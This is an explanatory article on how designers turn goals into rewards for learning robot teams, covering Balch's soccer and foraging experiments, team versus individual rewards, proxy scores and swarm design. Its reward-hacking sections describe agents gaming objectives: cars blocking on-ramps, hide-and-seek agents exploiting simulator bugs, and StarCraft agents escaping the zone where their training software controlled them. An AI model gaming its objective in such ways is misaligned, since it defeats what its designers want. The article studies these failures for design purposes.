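# Designing the objective instead of the behaviour: reward specification for learning robot teams

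## How learning turns the design of behaviour into the design of an objective

In machine learning, reward specification means expressing what a learning system should achieve as a number to maximize. The designer of a robot team chooses a team score, which rates the whole team's performance, and a reward for each robot, from which that robot learns. The designer no longer writes out what each robot should do. How well the team serves its purpose therefore depends heavily on how well these numbers express the intended goal, which is what the people who deploy the robots want.

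Simulated robot soccer shows the change on a small scale. Balch (1997), in *Learning Roles*, set teams of four simulated robots against each other. Every robot had the same three skills: move to the ball, get behind the ball (between the ball and its own goal), and move to the back third of the field. It chose among them knowing only whether it was behind the ball. Balch wrote one team's play by hand, and each player's behaviour amounts to a two-line table. A forward that is not behind the ball gets behind it, and one already behind the ball moves to it, bumping it toward the opponent's goal. The goalkeeper also gets behind the ball, but once there it moves to the back third of the field.

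The learning players on the other team got the same skills and the same fact, but their table was left blank. Two situations and three skills allow nine different players, and so 6,561 different teams of four. Balch supplied a reward instead of the table entries. In one version, every robot on the team received 1 when the team scored, −1 when the opponent scored, and 0 otherwise. Because both teams had the same skills and information, any difference in results had to come from how the learners filled in the table.

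### How a robot fills in its own table

A completed table of this kind is a policy, a rule by which a robot picks an action from what it senses. Reinforcement learning searches for a good policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) sets out the standard picture, in which the robot perceives its situation, acts, receives a single number as its reward, and finds itself in a new situation, without being told which action would have been best.

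The algorithm tries to maximise the total reward over the long run, which may mean passing up a reward now. It usually multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 as much as the same reward now. The way rewards are totalled is part of the objective, so changing it can change the robot's behaviour even when every reward stays the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with fixed rewards and three possible first moves. Move A is best if the rewards over the next five steps are added up, B is best if rewards are discounted at 0.9 (narrowly, at 59.0 against 58.5 for C), and C is best on the long-run average.

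Balch's robots used Q-learning, a method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), each standing for the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. A soccer player has six of these numbers, all zero at the start. After every step the algorithm revises one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

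Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate.

A robot behind the ball moves to it, and its team scores. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, chosen only for illustration, the entry for that choice goes from 0 to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.1. Later the robot is on the wrong side of the ball, gets behind it, and nobody scores. The reward is 0, but the new situation has an entry of 0.1, so the entry for getting behind the ball rises to 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0) = 0.009. The increase is small, but it gives credit to a move that only prepares a goal. After enough games, the robot takes the action with the highest entry in each situation, and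 those choices form a two-line table just like the ones Balch wrote by hand.

A single robot's estimates provably converge to the right values if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, α shrinks suitably, and the environment's probabilities stay fixed. The last condition fails in a team, because each robot's teammates are part of its environment and are also learning. Panait and Luke (2003), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe how one robot's improvement can make another's newly learned behaviour inappropriate. The robots may keep cycling through the same behaviours, or they may settle into an equilibrium, a joint behaviour in which no robot can raise its own reward by changing only its own actions. An equilibrium can be much worse than the best the team could do.

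### From writing rules to writing scores

Early work on robot groups mostly relied on hand-written behaviour. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, give Maja Matarić's 1994 "Nerd Herd" as an example, and say that researchers later moved to automated methods in the hope of handling harder problems. Kaelbling and colleagues called the promise of reinforcement learning "beguiling" because a programmer could use reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task, but they also warned of formidable computational obstacles. A year later, Balch wrote that learning can "shift the burden of behavior refinement from the designer to the robots", though he still designed the robots' skills himself.

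Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, considered large systems with little or no central control, such as a fleet of planetary exploration vehicles that a designer rates by the quality of the scientific data it collects. They proposed that every agent run reinforcement learning, which "converts the problem" into one of setting each agent's reward function so that the agents do not work at cross-purposes. They hoped this would spare designers from laboriously modelling the whole system. They also compared the designer with a government writing antitrust law. A government has to work with motives that people already have, whereas the designer of learning agents determines everything the agents pursue. This freedom has a drawback, because a learning robot has no common sense to fall back on when its reward leaves something out.

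Swarm robotics, the study of large groups of fairly simple robots without central control, made a similar shift from designing behaviour to designing an objective, but by a different route. Garzón Ramos and Hauert (2024), in *Designing robot swarms*, describe the older style as solving puzzles, such as finding the rules that make robots gather or divide up labour. The newer style treats design in general as an optimisation problem. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, describe the procedure. The designer states a mission as a performance measure. An algorithm then searches through possible control programs, tries them in simulation, and selects one that scores well, which the operator loads onto the robots. Most often the search imitates evolution, discarding poor programs and recombining or mutating good ones. It can use a single score for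 a whole run, with no reward at each step.

Their example is Fiorella, an imaginary gardener in Brussels, whose customers order grass-cutting or watering through a web form and describe their gardens. Her computers design the robot swarm's behaviour while she drives to the customer, and the robots start work when she arrives. She has no time to watch a trial run and correct it, so everything she and the customer care about must already be in the mission description or in the method that turns it into a score.

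Designers accept this because the alternative, programming the behaviour directly, is hard. They specify what the swarm should do as a group, but they can only program individual robots, each of which acts on what it senses nearby. Kuckling (2023) explains in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* that the programmer has to predict the combined effect of all the local interactions. Birattari and colleagues hold that in the general case nobody can derive the individual behaviour from the collective goal. Panait and Luke add that small changes in individual behaviour can change the group's behaviour unpredictably, so even when a program nearly works, it is hard to tell how to fix it.

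The case for automation is weaker than this may suggest, though. Kuckling grants that manual trial and error often gives reasonably good results, although it takes a lot of time and expertise. Birattari and colleagues state that someone with a single mission would do better to work on that mission directly, and that an automatic method is worthwhile only for a stream of missions. They also criticise a common research practice in which the designer runs the algorithm, looks at the behaviour, adds or removes terms in the objective, repeats this until the result is satisfactory, and then publishes only the final version. The designer in such a study has tuned the objective by hand instead of the rules, and readers cannot tell how much tuning it took. One response is to write objectives systematically. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) does this with a process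 that leads from a task description to measurable outcomes and then to their weights.

### What the designer still decides

The objective is only one of the designer's choices. Balch's robots used three noise-free sensors of the eight his simulator offered. He put walls along the sidelines, made the goal as wide as the field, and kept the opponent's strategy fixed. By his own account, he picked Q-learning arbitrarily. These choices limited what any reward could achieve. No reward could have taught his robots to pass to an unmarked teammate, because they had no passing skill and their tables had no entry for where teammates stood. Kuckling likewise notes that when a method assembles controllers from ready-made modules, the choice of modules restricts which missions it can handle.

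The training environment matters just as much once the robots are physical. Swarm researchers call the difference between simulation and the world the reality gap, and it often lowers performance on real robots. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a 1.2-metre humanoid entirely in simulation, which included a model of the robot's camera with noise and missed detections. In ten trials per position, the real robot scored roughly 80 to 90 percent of the time from near the goal and 60 to 70 percent from further back, about as well as in simulation. It also took up to 64 percent less time to kick than with a rule-based controller.

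One of their tests separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the environment. When the researchers removed the reward for tracking the ball, the robot still turned its head and body to keep the ball in view, presumably because it could not kick well otherwise. With the reward, it kept the ball nearer the centre of its view. A team from Tsinghua University used the controller as one module of the system that won the adult-size humanoid league at RoboCup 2025, the international robot soccer competition. These results concern one robot's skill, however, and are little help in deciding how to reward a team.

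### Where the result can depart from the wish

The person who has a goal is separate from the machine that maximises a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on expressing goals as rewards, treats this as a separate case and notes that the designer may observe more than the learning agent does. In a robot team, the intended goal is translated into a team score, the team score into a reward for each robot, and the rewards into the behaviour the robots learn. Any one of these steps can go wrong even if the other two are sound.

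Balch's team score shows how an objective can depart from the intended goal. A soccer team needs only one more goal than its opponent to win, but Balch rated his teams by goal difference. Goal difference and wins usually favour the same team. However, suppose one style of play wins every match 1–0, while another wins half its matches 9–0 and loses the rest 0–1. The average goal difference is 1 for the steady style and 4 for the erratic one, so the erratic style scores higher even though it wins half as often. The training record would not reveal the problem, because the score would rise as expected.

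A reward can also work in the situations its designer had in mind and fail in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) observe in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers check a reward against particular training scenarios, and that the same reward may produce unwanted behaviour in new ones, such as on a new type of terrain. In *Show me what you want* (Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues, 2023), the designer demonstrates what the swarm should do instead of writing a reward by hand, and an algorithm infers an objective from the demonstrations.

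A different kind of problem arises between the team score and the individual rewards. Bredeche and colleagues give the example of robots that carry food to a nest. Suppose the team score is the total amount delivered, which is what the owner wants, and each robot's reward is the amount it delivers itself. Every robot may then have reason to head for the largest patch of food, although the team might bring home more if some went elsewhere. Giving every robot the team score as its reward removes the conflict, but makes it harder for a robot to tell what its own actions contributed. Balch trained teams with both kinds of reward, and the choice determined whether they beat the hand-coded team or lost to it. The problem does not arise in the same form when a designer loads one program onto every robot and scores only the group, as in much evolutionary swarm design, because no robot then learns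 separately.

Even a faithful reward does not guarantee what the robots will learn. *R2D-RL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training environment for full eleven-a-side simulated soccer in which all the learners share one team reward. After 30 million training steps, teams trained with two standard learning algorithms still lost to a widely used hand-coded team by an average of 12.83 and 12.71 goals. These losses point to the difficulty of learning rather than to a wrong objective. Goals are rare in a full match, and eleven players acting at once make it hard to find the behaviour that leads to them. Longer training might narrow the margin, since 30 million steps take only one to three days at the speeds the paper reports for a single processor socket. Balch's learners, by contrast, each had nine policies to choose from and skills that already handled most of the task.

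## Writing the team's goal as a score

To turn a goal such as "gather at the target" or "monitor the coast" into a team score, often written G, the designer must decide what to count, over what period, how to combine the results of different robots, and how much to deduct for harm. Each choice can change which of two teams scores higher. How the designer then splits the score among the robots is a separate decision.

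### What to count, and over what period

Designers often score a team on something that is easy to measure and usually goes along with what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulation in which a few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The goal is to keep the total commute time of all vehicles low. Average speed is a reasonable substitute among ordinary drivers, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the automated cars to raise average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. Measured by commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than with automated cars that drove roughly as people do.

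The period over which the team is scored also matters. *Show me what you want* includes two swarm missions in which 20 robots have 180 seconds to gather on a black circle. In one, the score is the number of robots on the circle at the end, while in the other it is the sum of the counts at every time step.

Suppose a gathering task lasts 100 seconds. Team A brings 10 robots to the target at second 90, and team B keeps 6 robots there from second 10 onward. On the final count, A wins by 10 to 6. On accumulated time, A has 10 × 10 = 100 robot-seconds and B has 6 × 90 = 540, so B wins. The final count makes sense if a truck collects the robots at second 100, and accumulated time makes sense if the robots do useful work while they are at the target. The winner on accumulated time also depends on the length of the run. If the run continues and both teams stay where they are, their totals are equal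 at second 210, with 1,200 robot-seconds each, and after that A leads on both scores.

### Combining the robots' results and pricing harm

Suppose three robots each watch one stretch of coast, and the designer counts their readings. Team C's robots take 9, 9 and 0 readings, and team D's take 5 each. C wins 18 to 15 if the score is the sum of the readings, but D wins 5 to 0 if it is the minimum. The sum treats readings as interchangeable, which is wrong if an undetected oil spill on the unwatched stretch would defeat the purpose of the mission. With the minimum, extra work by any robot except the weakest leaves the score unchanged. A weighted sum is a compromise between the two. If readings from the third stretch count triple, for example, D wins 25 to 18.

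A score can also make repetition worth less. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, give each region a weight and multiply the value of the nth visit by γ^(n−1), where γ is at most 1. (This γ is not the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) With γ = 0.5, four visits to one region are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 times its weight, while one visit to each of four equally weighted regions is worth 4 times that weight. With γ = 1 the two plans tie, so the choice of γ can determine whether the fleet spreads out.

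A score does not penalise any harm it leaves out. In another mission from *Show me what you want*, the robots must spread through an arena while avoiding three forbidden circles. The score depends on the average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot, ignoring any robot in a forbidden circle, and is calculated only at the end of the run. A robot can therefore drive across all three circles on its way to a good position without worsening the score. That may be fine when the circles are black paint on a laboratory floor, but the same score would be a poor choice for robots working around flower beds, which they could damage by driving across them.

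If the collision penalty is too high, the team scores best by staying parked. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and carries a 10 percent risk of a collision. With a penalty of 5 points, a delivery is worth 0.5 points on average. With a penalty of 20, it is worth −1, which is less than the 0 points for not moving.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the written objective while failing the intended goal, as the cars on the on-ramps did. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the designer wrote down. J(π) stands for the total reward to expect from policy π. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

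J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of behaviour raises the written score and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense because it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner, though it sometimes gives equal scores to two sets when the owner prefers one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Rounding the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe, but if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable because it scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

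Safe simplifications are rare in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may use any policy, including those that pick actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards rates every policy the same. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When behaviour can vary continuously and the two sets of weights are not equivalent, some small change in behaviour always raises one sum and lowers the other.

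The result is more favourable for a finite list of policies, where some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit frequencies, taken as points in space, must not all lie on one line. Some such condition is needed because, with just two policies, a proxy can only rank them correctly, reverse their order or score them equally. Balch's soccer teams, with their two-line tables, are a finite case, but the theorem does not show that goal difference is an unhackable proxy.

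Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A hackable score may never be hacked, because training may never reach the policies that exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. All five of their simulated tasks, including the traffic task, fit this description. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

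It is probably the more useful of the two for a robot designer, who usually has some existing behaviour to compare with. But the result depends on that comparison, so a team that fails its owner badly does not count as hacking if the base policy was even worse.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most published cases of misspecified objectives are benign and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They also prove that, under certain conditions, extremely capable agents pursuing a fixed, outcome-based objective in a complex environment produce catastrophic results, while simple or random behaviour remains safe.

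### Hide-and-seek and the flaws of a simulator

Sometimes the score is reasonable and the flaw is in the simulator. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps, which the agents could move and lock in place. At each time step, every hider received 1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if the seekers could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. This score had no term for boxes or ramps, and it works like a minimum, since every hider receives −1 whether the seekers can see one hider or three.

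After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move it. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes before building.

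*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes further episodes from the same project. In an early version the playing area had no boundary, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backward forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area (−10, according to Baker and colleagues). Hiders later found they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall.

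Dharna and colleagues list these cases under weaknesses of the environment, though they add that the runaway hiders could equally count as a fault in the reward, since the researchers changed both. The seekers on their boxes did find the hiders. The researchers also wanted strategies that a person might try, but the score did not include this. A real robot standing on a box cannot drive it across the floor, so a policy that depends on box surfing would fail outside the simulator despite its high score.

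Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about teams of learning agents in the combat game StarCraft II that appeared to be getting steadily better at winning. The score would not have revealed the problem, but when the researchers looked at the agents' behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and did the fighting.

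### Treating means as ends

A designer may also reward a step toward the goal as if it were part of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a very small example in which even a slight mistake of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour.

The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state, which is the real goal, gives a large reward M. From the common state, "move" succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. From the instrumental state, "move" leads straight to the goal, and the agent then returns to the common state. This could represent a robot that waits a long time for an order, stops at a loading bay and makes a delivery.

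With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the loading bay a reward of 5 instead of −1, still only a twentieth of the reward for a delivery, a full round earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, while standing at the loading bay earns 5 per step. The best policy under this written reward is to go to the loading bay and never leave. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

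For the general result, Marklund and colleagues distinguish the reward r(s) of a state from its value V\*(s), which is roughly the reward above average that an agent can expect from that state onward if it acts as well as possible. The loading bay has low reward and high value. A written reward conflates the two if, apart from rescaling and adding a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V\*, with β greater than 0 and at most 1.

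The theorem holds for any fixed minimum for β, however small. If M is then large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average written reward earns a true average of −1. The minimum for β must be fixed before M and ε are chosen. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, the formula gives a threshold for β of just over 2 percent, and below it the best policy still makes deliveries. How small a mistake can cause this failure depends on how rare and how valuable the goal is.

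The theorem covers only this three-state example, and the researchers suspect that their definition of conflation is too restrictive for real settings. They expect similar problems where an agent cannot often visit highly rewarding states but can stay in states that lead towards high reward and give little themselves. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung.

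Learning the reward from people does not necessarily avoid the mistake, because people often choose an option for what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that an algorithm that wrongly assumes such choices reflect only immediate reward will, with unlimited data, learn V\* itself, up to a constant. Their proof assumes that people compare single steps from the same starting state and that the comparisons link all the states.

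### Inferring the score instead of writing it

Inverse reward design keeps the written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer wants. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer tests a robot in a world of grass, dirt paths and targets, and writes a reward that sends it to the target along the dirt. The robot later works in a world that also contains lava. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight through. But a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in the training world, which had no lava, so the designer's choice of reward gives no evidence about whether the robot should avoid it.

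The method turns this reasoning into a probability model. If the true reward is w\*, the probability that the designer writes w is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward, under w\*, of the behaviour that w produces in the training world).

Here β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on evidence, then gives a probability for each candidate true reward. The robot plans cautiously and avoids places where the plausible candidates differ. In simulated grid worlds it avoided the lava, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw terrain readings.

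The designer still has to supply a space of possible rewards, a model of the training world, and an estimate of β. Like *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the designer chose well for the training world, which limits what it can correct. If the designer scores the final count but wants accumulated time, and the difference already affects behaviour in training, the method will treat the final count as evidence of what the designer wants. The lava experiments also involved only one robot, and even with one, solving a planning problem for each candidate score is a major computational difficulty. For a team, the model would have to predict how all the robots behave together under each candidate.

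Demonstrations remove the need to write a score. *Show me what you want* presents Demo-Cho, a method in which each demonstration is an arrangement of the robots at the end of a mission. The method describes each arrangement by the robots' distances to coloured floor regions and to their nearest neighbours. It then looks for weights on those distances that separate the demonstrations from the behaviours it has produced so far, designs a new control program to score well under those weights, and repeats this 50 times.

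The researchers tried this on four missions with 20 robots and five demonstrations per mission. They compared Demo-Cho with two design methods that were given the original objective, and judged all three by that objective. The three performed about equally well in simulation, and all did worse on physical robots. Their results on physical robots were still similar in three missions, and in the fourth Demo-Cho matched the better of the other two methods. Two of the missions scored accumulated time, which a picture of final positions cannot show, yet Demo-Cho did no worse in simulation on those. However, Demo-Cho was allowed 500,000 simulation runs for each design, compared with 10,000 for the others.

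Demo-Cho sometimes inferred an objective that a person would not have written. For the mission with forbidden circles, it learned to reward having some robots close to each circle. Apart from two outliers, the robots still covered the arena satisfactorily, but this objective might well fail if someone moved the circles.

A Demo-Cho user doesn't have to write a formula, but the method's designers had to decide which landmarks and distances could matter. The method handles only missions that a user can describe with a final arrangement of robots. Without the original objective, the researchers would have needed another way to judge the results.

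A user can also choose between plans. Wilde and colleagues show the user two complete sets of tours for a robot fleet and ask which is better. Each answer updates the estimated region weights and the estimated rates at which repeat visits lose value. For the next question, the algorithm keeps the preferred plan and looks for another that would score much higher under some weights that still fit the answers. With two robots and 17 real protected areas, 20 choices were enough to find tours that scored 95 percent as high as a near-optimal plan computed from the user's true weights. The best competing way of selecting questions reached 82 percent. With four robots and 20 randomly generated regions, the figure was 89 percent.

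Users are less likely to confuse means with ends when they compare complete tours than when they compare single steps, because they can see where each plan leads. The users in these experiments were simulated, though, and their preferences had the mathematical form that the algorithm assumed. Real users may care about things that this form can't express. Someone still has to specify the regions, the possible rates of decline and each robot's travel budget. An extra visit can never lower this kind of score, so the fleet could not learn from any series of choices that a nesting site is better left alone.

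## Rewarding each robot or the whole team

A designer who has chosen a team score still has to decide what reward each robot learns from. The simplest options are a team reward, which gives every robot the team score, and an individual reward, which scores each robot on its own part in the result. Balch compared the two in robot soccer and later in an object-collecting task. The team reward did better in soccer and worse in collecting.

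### Soccer

The team reward in soccer gave every robot 1 for a goal by its team and −1 for a goal against. The individual reward at time step t depended on the same events, but only the robot closest to the ball received it:

R_individual(t) = 1 if this robot was closest to the ball when its team scored, −1 if it was closest when the opponent scored, and 0 otherwise.

Under the team reward, a goalkeeper earns a point when a forward scores, and the forward loses one when the goalkeeper misses a block. Over a whole game, the team reward adds up to the goal difference, which Balch used as the team's score.

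In each trial, four learners played 100 games against the hand-coded team, keeping their tables from one game to the next. A game ended when the two sides had scored a combined ten goals. Balch ran ten trials, or 1,000 games, for each reward. On average, learners given the team reward won by 6 goals to 4, even counting the early games in which they had learned little, while those given the individual reward lost by 4 to 6.

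The finished tables help explain the difference. All 40 robots that trained on the individual reward learned the policy of the hand-coded forward, which gets behind the ball and then moves to it. Their opponents were a goalkeeper and three forwards with that same policy. So after training, the two sides differed only in what the fourth robot does once it is behind the ball, which is one entry in its table.

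Teams trained with the team reward divided up the work. Each had one forward, one or two goalkeepers, and one or two players that Balch called "mid-backs", which always try to get behind the ball. The robots started out the same but could learn different behaviour because Q-learning involves some chance. They are often doing different things when a goal is scored, and the team reward strengthens whatever each of them was doing, including staying back. The individual reward mostly strengthens one choice, moving to the ball from behind it, whichever robot makes it.

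Balch suspected that the individual reward gave no robot a reason to defend. Suppose, for example, that a team with a goalkeeper wins 6–4, and the goalkeeper is closest to the ball for all four goals conceded and none of the goals scored. Its individual reward is −4, while the team's goal difference is +2. If it plays forward instead, the team loses 4–6, and each of the four robots is closest for an equal share of the goals scored and conceded. The robot then receives 4/4 − 6/4 = −0.5. Leaving the goal raises the robot's reward by 3.5 but lowers the team's goal difference by 4.

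Robots took longer to settle on a way of playing with the team reward. After 100 games, they were still changing their choice of skill in some situation 0.25 times per game on average, compared with 0.05 for the individual reward. In the teams that had not settled, one robot was switching between goalkeeper and mid-back. Balch did not know whether longer training would stop the switching, but these teams still won.

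### Collecting objects

In *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* (Balch, 1999), teams of one to eight simulated robots had to find red and blue objects scattered among obstacles and drop each one in the bin of its colour. The team score was the number of objects delivered correctly in a trial of fixed length. Each robot chose among six skills, such as wandering, approaching a red object and heading for the blue bin. Nine yes-or-no facts described a robot's situation, such as whether it could see a red object or had one in its gripper, giving 512 combinations, some of which cannot occur.

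The rewards had the form

R_individual(t) = a if this robot delivered an object at step t − 1, and −b otherwise;

R_team(t) = a if any robot on the team delivered an object at step t − 1, and −b otherwise,

where a and b are positive constants. Balch made the reward negative between deliveries because Q-learning then converges faster. For the team reward, the robots also had to communicate their deliveries to one another.

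He also tried a third reward, a shaped one adapted from Maja Matarić's work, which rewards intermediate steps. This reward was also individual. A robot was rewarded for picking up an object and for carrying it toward the bin, and penalised for carrying it away from the bin or dropping it elsewhere.

All the teams learned the task. Teams with the individual or shaped reward performed almost identically, and as well as the best hand-coded team, with no statistically significant difference. Teams with the team reward performed worst. Robots with the shaped reward settled on a behaviour fastest, but the extra rewards did not lead them to deliver more objects in the end. Balch therefore preferred to reward only deliveries unless learning had to be quick, because rewarding intermediate steps builds in more of the programmer's assumptions.

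Balch measured how much the robots on a team differed with a quantity he called social entropy. It groups robots that behave alike and computes

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of the team in group i. Four identical robots have an entropy of 0, and four different ones have an entropy of 2. A soccer team with one forward, one mid-back and two goalkeepers has 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is the figure Balch reports for the teams with the team reward. In collecting, too, the team reward gave the most varied teams at every size from two robots up. But there the more varied teams brought in fewer objects, and the correlation was strong.

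High entropy alone, however, is poor evidence that robots have taken on useful roles. The soccer players started with identical tables, so any variety had to develop during training. The collectors started with random tables, which made their teams as varied as possible at the outset, and some of the variety that remained under the team reward may be randomness that learning never removed.

Balch also ran the collecting task on one and two physical Nomad 150 robots. He measured their performance with random policies, transferred their tables to the simulator for training, then loaded the trained tables back onto the robots. He did this five times for each team size, and the robots collected far more after training than before. All these trials used the individual reward. They show that policies learned with that reward carried over to real robots, but the comparison between rewards comes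 only from simulation.

### Why the better reward changed with the task

Balch was not certain of the reason, but he believed that variety is more likely to help when a task needs several robots. He considered soccer such a task, whereas one robot can collect objects alone.

One way to make this precise is that deliveries, unlike goals, add up. Over N steps, a robot that makes d deliveries receives (a + b)d − bN. Summed over n robots, this is (a + b)D − nbN, where D is the team's total deliveries. The last term is fixed, so the individual rewards sum to the team score, up to scale and a constant. Kaminka and Douchan likewise model a foraging swarm's reward as the sum of the items its members collect.

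But the soccer rewards also add up, so adding up is not enough to make an individual reward safe. If "closest to the ball" means closest among teammates, exactly one robot on the team receives the 1 or the −1 for each goal, and the four individual rewards sum to the goal difference.

The two tasks differ in how one robot's gain affects its teammates. When a collector delivers an extra object, its teammates can mostly carry on as before, although they may lose an object they would have found or spend time avoiding a collision. In soccer, a robot can improve its own record by leaving a teammate to incur the penalty, as the goalkeeper does in the example above. This is an inference from the two reward formulas, as Balch did not measure how much the robots' rewards depended on one another.

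The size of the learning problem may also have mattered. A soccer player had six table entries to estimate, while a collector had up to 512 × 6 = 3,072. If eight collectors are equally productive, seven out of eight team rewards that a robot receives come from other robots' deliveries, and it gets credit for them even if it was wandering aimlessly at the time. Enough games may average out this noise when there are six entries, but this is much harder with thousands. The soccer and collecting tasks differed in both the need for roles and the difficulty of learning, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of the two.

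Other work suggests that neither result supports a general rule about variety. Kaminka and Douchan argue that foraging swarms can do better when their members adapt to different roles, even though the swarm's reward is a plain sum. *Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* compared individual and team reward signals in a task where robots had to work in pairs. Policies that allowed teammates to specialise generally did at least as well as policies that forced them to be alike.

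### Selecting robots singly or as teams

Evolutionary methods involve a similar choice. The algorithm scores the robots over whole runs, then selects control programs to copy into the next generation. It can select the programs of the best individual robots, whichever teams they are in, or those of all the robots in the best teams. The designer must also decide whether the members of a team are clones running one program or unrelated robots with different programs. For unrelated robots, individual selection works much like an individual reward, and team selection like a team reward.

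In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested all four combinations. Ten simulated robots searched a three-metre-square arena that held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Each robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. It could also, without penalty, switch on a blue light that the other robots could see.

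Telling others about the food did put a robot at an indirect disadvantage. Only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place. But the team as a whole gained from having more robots at the food.

Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 500 generations. Individual selection picked the best 200 of the 1,000 robots, and team selection picked all the robots in the best 20 teams. The researchers ran every combination 20 times, and again with the blue lights disabled.

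Cloned robots under team selection evolved a working signal. In 12 of the 20 runs they lit up mainly near the food, and in the other 8 mainly near the poison. Food signalling scored 259.6 on average, about 32 percent more than the 197.0 for poison signalling. Yet none of the poison-signalling populations switched during the last 200 generations. A robot that changed its signal would mislead teammates that still responded in the old way, so the worse convention was stable. Rewarding the team removed the conflict between robots but didn't guarantee that they would evolve the better signal.

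Unrelated robots selected individually, for their own scores alone, tended by contrast to switch on their lights far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, the other robots were still attracted to the light. These teams did significantly worse than the same kind of team with its lights disabled, whereas working lights improved team performance in the other three combinations.

Floreano and colleagues suggest how this came about. Early on, robots flashed at random. Since they gathered at the food, most of the light came from there, and robots that moved toward blue light found food sooner. Once robots moved toward the light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by flashing elsewhere.

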